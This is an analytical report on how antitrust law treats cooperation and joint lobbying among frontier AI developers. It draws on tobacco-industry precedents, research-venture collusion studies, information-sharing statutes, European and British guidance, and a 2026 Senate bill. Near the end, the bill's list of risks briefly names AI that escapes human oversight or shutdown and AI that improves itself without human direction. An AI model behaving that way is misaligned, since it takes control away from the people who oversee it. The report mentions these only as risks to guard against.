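An agreement not to advertise a safer product restrains competition, so antitrust law can apply to it. A joint campaign against regulation is usually shielded from antitrust liability by the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, according to an FTC staff report.

*Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) concerned 24 railroads that had hired a public relations firm to turn the public and lawmakers against long-distance truckers. The firm disguised much of its material as the views of independent citizens' groups. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not forbid the campaign, even though the railroads wanted to damage their competitors and had misled the public. It reasoned that officials need to hear what people want, and that Congress wrote the Act to regulate business, not politics.

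In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a union and several large coal companies had allegedly lobbied the Secretary of Labor for a higher minimum wage at companies selling coal to a federal power agency, which would make it harder for small mines to compete. The Court held that joint efforts to influence officials do not violate antitrust law even if they are intended to eliminate competition. By the same reasoning, large AI developers could jointly lobby for mandatory tests that they knew small developers could not afford.

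The doctrine does not protect a sham, such as a series of baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a competitor. It also did not protect the steel makers in *Allied Tube*, who packed the meeting of a private standards body. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington refused court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. They were free to lobby together for higher fees, but the Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se. AI developers may likewise ask Congress to slow the whole industry, but this decision suggests that they could not jointly withhold new models until Congress agreed.

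Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects lies. When the cigarette makers argued that it protected their statements, the D.C. Circuit ruled that it does not cover deliberate falsehoods or statements meant to defraud consumers. R.J. Reynolds (2010) complained to the Supreme Court that the ruling extended fraud law to "public policy opinions", but the Court declined to hear the case. The Third Circuit has been more lenient. The American Antitrust Institute (2025), an advocacy group, objects that the Third Circuit's interpretation shields companies from antitrust claims even when they knowingly mislead the officials who decide their cases.

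The Third Circuit also heard a case in which wholesalers alleged that the cigarette makers had used their settlement with the states to create a cartel and raise prices. According to the American Antitrust Institute, the court agreed that the wholesalers had described an antitrust violation, but held that Noerr-Pennington protected the companies anyway. Rivals may therefore be able to obtain through the government some of what they could not lawfully arrange among themselves.

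### What the AI companies ask for together

The Frontier Model Forum lists five written comments to the US government between September 2024 and March 2026, along with Meserole's testimony to Congress. Most of the comments went to federal bodies that set technical standards or test models, and anyone can read them on the Forum's website.

In its proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked the government to invest in ways of measuring AI capabilities and risks, work with foreign testing institutes, and support voluntary evaluations by government experts before and after a model's release. It did not ask for protection from lawsuits or state laws, but it also did not propose any binding duties for developers. A year later, in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), the Forum thanked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for developing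 "voluntary guidelines" on AI agents.

The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policy measures. He nevertheless advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels". Whether to create a new channel, as *AI Integrity* proposes, is an open policy question. Meserole also asked for clarity about when information that companies voluntarily give agencies might become public.

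Whether this is lobbying depends on the definition. Mark Fagan, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Fortune (2023) that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count. The definition in the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act is narrower and excludes testimony to a congressional committee and written comments in a public proceeding. The Forum can therefore give the government its members' shared advice and still truthfully say that it does not lobby in the legal sense.

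That advice has been fairly ordinary so far. More than 80 organisations and individuals commented on the Center's questions about AI agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists "Don't build a new regime" as its first lesson from the comments. Others besides frontier developers shared the Forum's preference for building on existing rules and institutions.

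The companies also work through broader trade groups, which do lobby. In 2024 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. A trade group can spare its members the embarrassment of opposing a popular bill under their own names. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how Philip Morris used trade groups this way against a Massachusetts rule on disclosing cigarette ingredients. The company used polling to find other industries it could draw into the dispute, then worked through trade associations to create the appearance of broad local opposition.

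### Where the companies oppose one another

Frontier developers have been far less united in politics than the cigarette makers were. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in their own names, while Musk supported it. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill, and Anthropic endorsed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. The companies are also divided over distillation.

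Some of their money has also gone to opposing sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group formed in 2025 that favours light national rules over separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards.

These disagreements make a secret common position harder to maintain, because a company that wants stricter rules has a reason to reveal what its rivals would prefer to hide. The companies could still agree on narrower points. Those that fight over state laws may all prefer to choose their own evaluators, and several would benefit from the antitrust exemption that Amodei has requested.

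### Measuring industry influence

The economist George Stigler, whose theory of cartels appeared in the first section, also argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this idea, known as regulatory capture, to AI. The risk is greater where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

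One way to capture a regulator is to supply so much technical information that nobody else can keep up. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in public comments to US agencies. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, and kept 2,664 after removing short submissions, duplicates and other unsuitable files. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

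Businesses cited less evidence than most other organisations. A comment of typical length cited about 4 sources if it came from a business, about 7 from a trade association, just over 9 from a civil society group and nearly 10 from a university. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations may divide the work, with the associations making the legal arguments.

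Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only 10 of those 38 were businesses. Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone offer little support for the idea that industry captures regulators by controlling information.

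This is useful evidence against one theory of influence, but it is little help in judging how much influence AI developers have. The business category included companies of every kind, and the researchers did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. A company with few footnotes may still persuade an agency that needs its cooperation. The method would also miss some coordination, because the researchers removed nearly identical comments, which rivals would send if they had agreed on a text.

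Earlier research on whether comments affect rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yackee and others which found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on the final rules. They also cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments involved no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups but rejected them.

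Companies can also influence policy by taking part in the research that officials read. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a 2024 article that called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence. Five of the article's 17 authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. This does not show that the article's advice was wrong, or that companies arranged it, but officials might have read it differently if they had known about the ties. The example also involves individual researchers, so it is very different from the lawyer-directed projects at the Council for Tobacco Research.

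None of this research tests whether frontier developers coordinate their politics through the Forum. Researchers could test this by comparing the members' separate submissions before and after the Forum took a position, and checking whether companies that had disagreed began to make the same arguments.

### Technical knowledge and control of the agenda

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that letting AI companies shape their own regulation is a mistake even if their leaders mean well. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that all of Amodei's proposals for pacing would benefit Anthropic. A safety forum could make this problem worse by presenting several companies' shared interests as neutral expert advice. The Forum's board consists largely of its members' policy and public affairs staff, who are well placed to agree on such a message.

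The comparison with tobacco is weak in one obvious respect, because the Forum's members publicise the dangers of their products, while the cigarette makers denied theirs. If AI companies formed a common front, it would more likely concern which dangers deserve attention and who should manage them. In its 2025 submission, the Forum says that it concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These are serious risks and a sensible specialty for a technical body, but they come mostly from people who misuse a model. Officials who relied too heavily on the Forum might hear less about harms that follow from the companies' ordinary business, such as lost jobs or concentrated market power.

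The Forum's defenders can reply that governments need what the companies know. Only a developer can fully explain how it trained an unreleased model or what went wrong in an internal incident. Fagan expected lawmakers to treat the Forum cautiously but use its knowledge, and told Fortune that policymakers are responsible for preventing undue influence.

The US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to join the committee that planned its work on a less hazardous cigarette. The institute assumed that the companies wanted to sell safer products, and they had technical knowledge that it lacked. Decades later, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, invited tobacco companies to share information for a report on reducing the harm from smoking. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*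 uses internal documents to show that the companies had their legal and regulatory staff deliver carefully prepared messages and were satisfied with the result.

The government could obtain technical knowledge without giving companies this much control. For example, an agency could choose the tests and decide which risks to study next, while requiring the developer to hand over its test results and answer questions about them. The developer's engineers might still argue that a test was badly designed, and the agency could ask a competitor or a university whether they were right.

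Voluntary agreements can also give an industry political influence. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document prepared for a large British tobacco company. The document showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary codes on marketing and labelling did not work, but promoted them to prevent mandatory rules and gain access to governments. The AI companies' record is better in one respect, because lawmakers later built on their voluntary safety frameworks. Lawmakers have not yet built on the joint commitment the companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The tobacco precedent will look more relevant if Congress later proposes binding rules and the signatories respond that their promises make those rules unnecessary.

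### Remedies outside antitrust law

Because antitrust law doesn't prohibit most joint lobbying, the public must rely on other protections. Fraud law can punish deliberate lies, but in the tobacco case the judgment came 52 years after the Frank Statement. Evidence can also disappear in the meantime. According to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*, the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because 11 of its executives and officers had violated an order to preserve documents.

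Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, open their litigation documents to the public, and not recreate their joint research and public relations bodies. Much of what researchers now know about the industry's political work comes from those documents, though the information would have helped smokers in the 1960s far more than it helps historians now.

Better lobbying disclosure could reveal some coordination while it is happening. Companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports listing the bills and issues they worked on, the agencies or chambers they contacted, and roughly how much they spent. They do not have to say which side they took or which officials they met. If companies had to state their positions, outsiders could see whether a developer that publicly supports safety rules was privately asking for exceptions. Trade associations could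 also name the members that paid for each campaign, which would make it harder for a company to hide its role.

The Forum already publishes its written comments. After private meetings, officials could likewise publish who attended, what each company proposed and any documents the companies left behind. This would have helped the smaller developers that complained about the secret White House talks in August 2026. Agencies would sometimes need to withhold details, such as an unpatched vulnerability, but they could still publish a company's views on who should have to report one.

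Disclosure is of limited use if nobody in government can judge the companies' technical claims. The think tank Third Way considers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's $15 million budget too small for it to test models reliably and systematically. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. At that salary, the Center's budget would pay for 37 people and leave almost nothing for computing power.

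The pay gap also threatens the independence of evaluators who work inside the companies. Karpf warns that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there. If the company pays the evaluator a competitive salary instead, the evaluator depends on the company. Congress could avoid part of this dilemma by charging large developers a fee and using it to pay public evaluators well. This would work only if the developers had no say over whom the government hired or how much it spent. A waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had assessed would also help, though it might discourage some good engineers from becoming evaluators.

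## Earlier antitrust protections for cooperation and how they were used

Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver has several American precedents. Since 1950 Congress has given competitors limited protection when they prepare for national emergencies, do research together or warn one another about cyberattacks. The antitrust agencies have also given informal assurances. None of these gives companies general permission to fix prices. They differ mainly in how much protection a company gets and how closely officials supervise it.

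### Joint research and standards

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to help American companies compete, particularly with Japanese ones. It extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. In 1993 Congress said that antitrust law "may have been mistakenly perceived to inhibit" useful cooperation on innovation, and supporters of AI developers make a similar argument today.

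The current U.S. law, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, covers basic research, engineering tests, prototypes, production and the exchange of research data. Courts must judge a covered venture under the rule of reason, whether or not its members have notified the authorities. If the members do notify the Justice Department and the FTC, anyone who later sues them successfully over the notified conduct can recover only the actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. A customer who lost $100 million would receive roughly that amount instead of $300 million. The members can still be found liable, and a court can still order them to stop the conduct.

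The members have 90 days after signing their agreement to file a notice that names them and describes their aims. They must file again whenever the membership changes. The agencies publish a short summary and keep the rest confidential. They do not approve the venture, and no official attends its meetings.

The Act does not protect agreements to divide a market or to restrict what members make and sell outside the venture. Members may exchange prices, costs or sales figures only if the venture reasonably requires it. They cannot limit one another's separate research, except to prevent misuse of the venture's confidential information. The American car makers' joint research on exhaust might have qualified for protection, but their agreement on common installation dates would not have.

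A standards body qualifies only if its procedures are open, balance the interests involved, and provide for consensus and appeals. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part. In a case like *Allied Tube*, a fire safety association that had filed a notice would owe at most single damages, while steel makers that packed its meeting with supporters would still owe triple damages.

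### Did protected ventures help firms collude?

Joint research gives companies regular reasons to meet and a new way to punish a partner that undercuts their prices, by excluding it from a valuable project. But a venture that lowers its members' costs can make them compete harder.

Detected cartels are a poor sample, so in *Do research joint ventures serve a collusive function?* Goeree and Helland looked instead at what companies did when collusion became riskier. In 1993 the Justice Department revised its leniency policy so that the first cartel member to confess, along with its executives, automatically escaped criminal charges if no investigation had begun. Leniency applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Cartel members now had more reason to distrust one another, but a company that joined ventures purely for the research had no obvious reason to change its behaviour.

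Goeree, who now publishes as Michelle Sovinsky, released the final version in 2022 under the same title. It covers ventures formed between 1986 and 2001 in three industries with a history of antitrust suits. Sovinsky estimated that the policy change cut the average probability of joining a venture by 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% among telecommunications companies and 33% among oil refiners. The 2019 version gave an average fall of 30%.

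These percentages measure the relative fall in a firm's chance of joining a venture, so they do not mean that a third or more of the ventures were cartels. If a computer maker had a 10% chance of joining a particular venture before the change, a 41% fall would leave it with a 5.9% chance. The estimates also depend heavily on how one defines a market, ranging from 21% to 90% for computer and semiconductor makers.

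Congress widened the Act to cover production in the same year that the leniency policy changed. That should have encouraged more ventures, so it can't explain the fall in filings. But the leniency policy applied to all American companies at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison, and Sovinsky accepts that filings may have dropped partly for other reasons. An honest company might also have avoided ventures with competitors for fear that a partner's confession would draw it into an investigation.

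Some research venture partners did collude. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and received fines of more than $732 million. Micron had also taken part, but it sought amnesty and paid no criminal fine. The companies had belonged to various research ventures, though they might have fixed prices even if they had never worked together on research.

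*Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2010) used market shares to distinguish useful ventures from harmful ones. If a venture makes its members more efficient, they should sell more and take customers from outsiders. If the members use it to restrict output, outsiders should gain some of the lost sales. Suppose ten firms each sell 100 units, and four that share a venture cut their sales to 80 each. If the other six then sell 110 each, total sales fall from 1,000 to 980, and the four members' share falls from 40% to about 33%.

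The researchers started from all 785 ventures registered under the Act between 1985 and 1999. On average, joining a venture made no clear difference to a company's market share. Companies gained share when their ventures included no direct competitors, which suggests that the research made them more efficient. They tended to lose share when their ventures included direct competitors, and the loss was clearest for companies connected to many competitors.

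Looking at a single venture can understate those connections. In 1999 Chevron met at most five of its 31 competitors in any one venture, but nine across all its ventures. Duso and colleagues estimated that the danger of collusion began when a company's ventures linked it to about 18% of its direct competitors. The authorities could calculate each company's share from the notices they already receive, but only by combining the memberships of many ventures.

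The 18% threshold would be a poor rule for a market of five companies, where a single partner is already 25% of a company's competitors. The typical industry in the data had 34 companies, some of which probably did not compete with one another. The method also can't detect a cartel that includes every company in the market, because no outsider would be left to gain sales.

Some evidence in the ventures' favour comes from semiconductors, one of the industries in which Sovinsky found the largest fall in joining. Gugler and Siebert, in *Market Power versus Efficiency Effects of Mergers and Research Joint Ventures*, concluded that research ventures there were a viable alternative to mergers, which can bring similar efficiencies but may do more harm to competition. Both findings can hold, since a venture can lower costs and still give some members a convenient place to discuss prices. The evidence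 that some ventures served collusion is fairly good, but nobody has shown how many did or how much more customers paid as a result.

### Warnings about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to a narrower activity. Companies may share with one another technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious web address or a new hacking technique, and ways to defend against it. Sharing these for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law, so a court does not have to weigh the harms and benefits.

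According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the Act also protects companies from other lawsuits over sharing information and exempts the shared information from public disclosure laws. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information that is not directly related to a cybersecurity threat. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice issue guidance, but companies do not need permission from either to share a warning with each other.

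The exemption does not allow companies to fix prices, divide markets or organise a boycott. It also excludes exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists and plans for future competition. Two banks could therefore share the network addresses used to attack them, but could not use the Act to defend a joint decision to stop serving a customer.

The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026 but is due to expire on 11 December. Congress originally passed it for ten years and let it lapse on 30 September 2025. About six weeks later, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). On 3 February, President Trump signed another extension, to 30 September 2026, which applied retroactively to the first lapse, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry date to December (DiMolfetta,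 2026).

On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal of the information sharing law in its annual defense bill. The House version of the bill contains such a renewal, but the Senate version does not. In *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, Starks (2026) reports that the main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who wants new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency because he believes it has threatened free speech. His objection has little to do with competition between companies.

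The Congressional Research Service expects that companies may share less if the Act expires. Retroactive renewal only partly solves this problem, because although it protects companies that kept sharing during a lapse, their lawyers could not have known in October 2025 that Congress would later protect them.

### Agreements with officials in the room

Companies get antitrust protection under the Defense Production Act of 1950 only if they accept close supervision. Section 708 allows the federal government to bring competitors together in a "voluntary agreement" to meet a national defense need, a term that now includes emergencies such as pandemics. Before the agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must consult the head of the FTC and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.

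A federal official sponsors the agreement and attends the meetings, and the participants must keep records that antitrust officials can inspect. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. Participants sued under antitrust law have a defense for what they did under the agreement if they can prove that they followed its terms. They lose the defense if they acted in order to violate antitrust law.

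The government has long used such agreements to secure commercial ships for the military. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set one up for companies that made and distributed medical supplies. If two distributors of face masks had privately agreed that one would supply hospitals in New York and the other hospitals in Florida, they would have looked like they were illegally dividing the market, even if masks reached patients sooner. Under the agency's agreement, they could plan deliveries together, with officials present to judge whether the emergency required the coordination.

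Supervision makes the process slow. The agreement came five months after the president declared a national emergency over Covid-19 in March 2020. A company that needs to warn competitors about an attack immediately can't wait for a sponsor, a legal finding and a formal meeting. The procedure is better suited to a shared plan that will last for months.

### Asking the Justice Department first

Companies that are unsure whether a specific plan would violate antitrust law can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe the plan and submit supporting documents, and the Department may reply that it does or does not currently intend to challenge the plan. The Department considers only proposed conduct, so companies can't use the procedure to clear something they are already doing. It normally publishes both the request and its reply.

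In 1985 the Department gave this kind of assurance to the four American manufacturers of centrifugal pumps for electrical utilities, which wanted to research pump performance together. Sovinsky cites the letter among several examples of research that the authorities have indicated they will not challenge. If these four were the country's only makers, the venture included every American competitor. A fixed limit on market share would have excluded them, but the Department could consider what they planned to study.

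The letter offers less protection than either statute. The Department can change its mind if the plan turns out to harm competition, and the FTC, state governments and customers can still sue. The letter is useful mainly because the companies have to describe their plan precisely and can later point to that description if somebody accuses them of doing something else.

### The safety zone for pooled statistics

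From the 1990s until 2023, companies that pooled statistics could also rely on a published safety zone, a set of conditions under which the agencies would not normally challenge them. The agencies wrote it for health care, but companies in other industries treated it as generally applicable. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, from a technology policy think tank, lists its conditions:

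- A third party had to manage the survey.
- The companies' data had to be more than three months old.
- At least five companies had to contribute to each statistic.
- No company's data could make up more than 25% of a statistic, and nobody could be able to work out another contributor's figures.

The Justice Department withdrew the safety zone in February 2023, calling the old policy "overly permissive" on information sharing, and the FTC followed that July. Department officials argued that companies could use modern software to draw useful conclusions from old or combined data, and that using a third party did not necessarily make an exchange safe. When the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation in December 2024, they said such documents risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the antitrust statutes.

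ITIF replies that no legal or economic development justified ending the zone, and wants the agencies to restore and expand it. The best-known harmful exchanges do not show that the zone's conditions were too weak. The American Action Forum thinks Agri Stats probably operated outside the zone, since its reports allegedly made companies easy to identify. The Danish concrete figures would not have met the conditions either, because they identified each plant. The agencies' argument about software is harder to dismiss, because a limit that hid a company's identity in 1996 may not do so now.

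In a market of about five frontier developers, the companies would have difficulty meeting the old zone's conditions. If there were only five, all of them would have to take part in every survey. Their sizes would also have to be similar. If they accounted for 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% of whatever the survey measured, the largest would exceed the limit.

Even five equal contributors could learn a good deal about one another from a published average. Suppose each spends $2 billion a quarter on computing power, and the average then rises to $2.4 billion. A developer whose own spending has not changed knows that the other four together spent an extra $2 billion. If three of them have opened no new data centres, it can guess that the fourth is preparing a larger model. In a survey of 50 companies, the same $2 billion would raise the average by only $40 million, and any of the other 49 might be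 responsible.

The zone was also a poor match for safety warnings. A developer needs to hear about a new jailbreak within days, and the report must describe the particular technique, so a three-month-old average would be useless. A quarterly survey of spending might have met the conditions if the developers were similar in size, but it would help much less with safety and more with predicting a competitor's plans.

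The general guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024 contained two more safety zones. One covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of a market, as long as the rule of reason applied. If five developers had equal shares, any two would have 40% and exceed the limit. The other covered joint research that left at least three independent competitors able and motivated to do similar work. Two of the five developers could have cooperated under that rule, but three could not, because only two competitors would have remained. Companies outside a safety zone were not necessarily breaking the law, but they lacked the assurance that the agencies would not challenge them.

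### European and British guidance

The European Union updated its rules on joint research and its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2023. The research regulation automatically exempts many agreements between competitors whose combined market share is no more than 25%. Felstead quotes its reasoning that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. The exemption does not cover agreements that fix prices or, in most cases, limit output, and partners must stay free to do independent research in unrelated fields. Competitors above the 25% threshold must assess their agreements individually under Article 101.

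The 2023 guidelines also include a chapter on sustainability agreements, such as a joint promise to use less packaging. Competitors can agree on a sustainability standard with little legal risk if they develop it openly, let others adopt it, force nobody to join and share no unnecessary commercial information. Each participant must remain free to set itself a higher standard. In addition, either the participants' combined market share must be no more than 20%, or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. The second option could help a concentrated industry because it has no market share limit.

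An agreement that restricts competition can still qualify under Article 101(3) if its benefits make up for the harm to the affected customers. The European Commission accepts that these customers may share in a benefit to society, such as cleaner air, but the group of customers must largely overlap with the group that benefits. For example, a cleaner fuel might cost drivers in a city an extra €10 million a year and give the city's residents €30 million in better health. The agreement could pass this part of the test if drivers receive €12 million of that benefit, but it would fail if they receive only €4 million, even though the city as a whole is better off.

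The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) went further for climate change in its Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023. Companies whose agreement reduces greenhouse gas emissions may count the climate benefits to all UK consumers, including people who never buy the product. In the fuel example, a comparable climate benefit of £30 million would count in full against a £10 million cost to drivers. The CMA limited this approach to climate change because of the exceptional scale of the threat, so agreements on other environmental problems must still compensate the affected customers.

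Companies can bring a draft environmental agreement to the CMA for informal advice. The CMA does not expect to fine companies that disclosed the relevant facts and dealt with any concerns it raised. In one early case, it published its advice on a Fairtrade Foundation plan for supermarkets to jointly commit to buying more Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa. As with an American business review letter, the companies get an answer about a specific plan before they act, but the advice does not prevent customers from suing.

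## Proposals to protect AI safety cooperation from antitrust law

Supporters of new antitrust protection for AI developers argue that companies avoid useful safety work because their lawyers fear a lawsuit. In 2026 they proposed official guidance, a safe harbor, changes to existing statutes, a new exemption and a waiver. Most of these would protect companies that exchange warnings and test results. Some would also allow rivals to agree to develop AI more slowly, which is a much bigger change because such an agreement directly limits what customers can buy.

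### Does fear of antitrust law hold back safety work?

A company's lawyers can advise against cooperation even if no court has ever punished such cooperation. Suppose a researcher wants to warn a competitor about a new kind of failure. The company values the exchange at $1 million, because the competitor will probably share warnings in return, but its lawyers see a 0.5% chance of a lawsuit that ends in $400 million of triple damages. The expected cost is $2 million, which is more than the exchange is worth, so the company doesn't send the warning, although it is almost certainly legal and might have protected many people outside the company. If the company risked only single damages of about $133 million, the expected cost would fall to $0.67 million and it would send the warning.

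Developers have complained about this uncertainty for years. In a 2023 comment quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination antitrust law permits. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their in-house lawyers' caution when speaking off the record, and slow legal review can discourage busy researchers from asking for permission. In a 2024 analysis quoted in the same article, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that, without guidance or a safe harbor, in-house lawyers were "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees."

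Much of this evidence is second-hand, and most of it comes from people who want the law clarified or changed. Anonymous remarks can't establish what lawyers advised. A company may also find it convenient to blame antitrust law for secrecy that protects its commercial lead. The most specific evidence is Meserole's public testimony that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation, though he too was asking for clearer rules.

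The withdrawal of the general guidelines in December 2024 probably did less damage than some supporters of new rules suggest. The guidelines' safety zones would not have covered a collaboration among all the leading developers, and the agencies kept a 2014 policy statement that supports sharing technical information about cyber threats. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months after the withdrawal, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Google, Microsoft and other companies a preview of its Mythos model for defensive security work. The companies went ahead even though, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute notes, some antitrust experts thought the coalition risked violating the Sherman Act.

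Fear of antitrust law has not stopped developers from exchanging jailbreaks, but it seems to have discouraged them from planning joint action against distillers. The fear may be justified in the case of an agreed pause, since Felstead thinks Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against one under current law. Guidance can reassure a company that wrongly believes sharing a warning is illegal, but it is much less useful when the company's lawyers have understood the law correctly and Congress would have to change it.

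### New guidelines and a safe harbor

On 23 February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for public comments on replacement guidelines. Several commenters, including the research organisation RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and former FTC general counsel Alden Abbott, urged the agencies to cover AI security risks in the guidelines.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute proposed a safe harbor within the guidelines, partly to limit the need for "heavy-handed regulation". It would cover joint work on cybersecurity and on safety problems such as hallucinations, meaning facts that a model invents. The institute adopts Abbott's list of conduct that should fall outside the protection:

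- Agreements on price, output, wages or the division of customers.
- Restraints that have nothing to do with the project's legitimate aims.
- Rules that shut out other companies without a technical or investment reason.
- Exchanges of competitively sensitive information that the project does not need.

Because the safe harbor excludes agreements on output, it would not cover an agreement to slow development. Its scope is otherwise generous, since it includes work on hallucinations, which developers already have a commercial reason to reduce because customers notice them and can switch to a more accurate model. The case for cooperation is stronger for risks such as biological weapons, where most of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

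Felstead wants new guidelines to go further and explain when the agencies would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Even then, a court hearing a customer's lawsuit could apply the per se rule, and later officials could withdraw the guidelines.

Cybersecurity offers a fairly encouraging precedent. In 2014 the agencies found that some companies hesitated to share threat information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. That April they announced that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing, and 20 months later Congress wrote that assurance into law. According to Just Security, the statute may not have changed much about what antitrust law permitted, and its main benefit was greater certainty. But 20 months is a long time if Amodei is right that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could appear within 6–12 months.

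A business review letter could settle a narrower question sooner. Just Security objects that these letters often take months, which is too slow for an urgent vulnerability. However, the Forum could ask once about its members' plan to counter distillation, then rely on the answer in many later cases. In June its members had not yet begun to discuss countering distillation, so a plan for it could still have qualified as proposed conduct. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department encourage developers to request these letters.

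The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security published its article, after the bill was introduced in late July. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November.

### What the Banks-Schiff bill says about sharing

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create a new antitrust exemption. Banks promoted it mainly as a defense against Chinese spying, judging by the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers much more than spying. It lists six risks:

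- A "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) steals, copies or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.
- People lose much of their ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system.
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI to improve without human direction, in a way that could cause any of the first four.
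- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that could cause any of these harms or would benefit a covered nation.

The bill's first protection allows companies to exchange information about these risks and assist each other with them. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one developer could lend engineers to another to help fix a flaw. The companies must act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of security, which means that only an "insubstantial part" of what they do may serve any other purpose.

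A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, it could withhold a warning about a rival's unreleased model from the staff who plan its own launches. That would reduce the danger of sharing information about capabilities, though a court would have to decide which controls were reasonable.

Sharing does not qualify if it amounts to price fixing, market division, monopolisation or a boycott, or if the companies exchange price or cost information. The drafters took this list from the 2015 cybersecurity law but left out two items, customer lists and plans for future competition. They may have wanted to let developers compare suspicious accounts and warn one another about models still in training. But without those items, only the purpose test and internal controls keep companies from misusing launch dates and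 training plans.

Under the bill, developers could share evidence about a Chinese company's distillation if it posed a significant threat to national security, but evidence about an American start-up only if its unauthorised access risked one of the other serious harms. The exemption would probably not cover sharing evidence about a start-up that merely sold a cheaper copy with the safeguards intact.

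A company that invokes the exemption must prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and with the required exclusive purpose. Customers could still sue, and a company might have to hand over internal documents before a court decided whether the exemption applied. In the example of the unsent warning, the bill would make the company less likely to lose a lawsuit, but it would not eliminate the cost of defending one.

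### Permission to slow down together

The U.S. Senate bill's second protection covers agreements to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Companies must first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period, so they could begin the restriction the same day.

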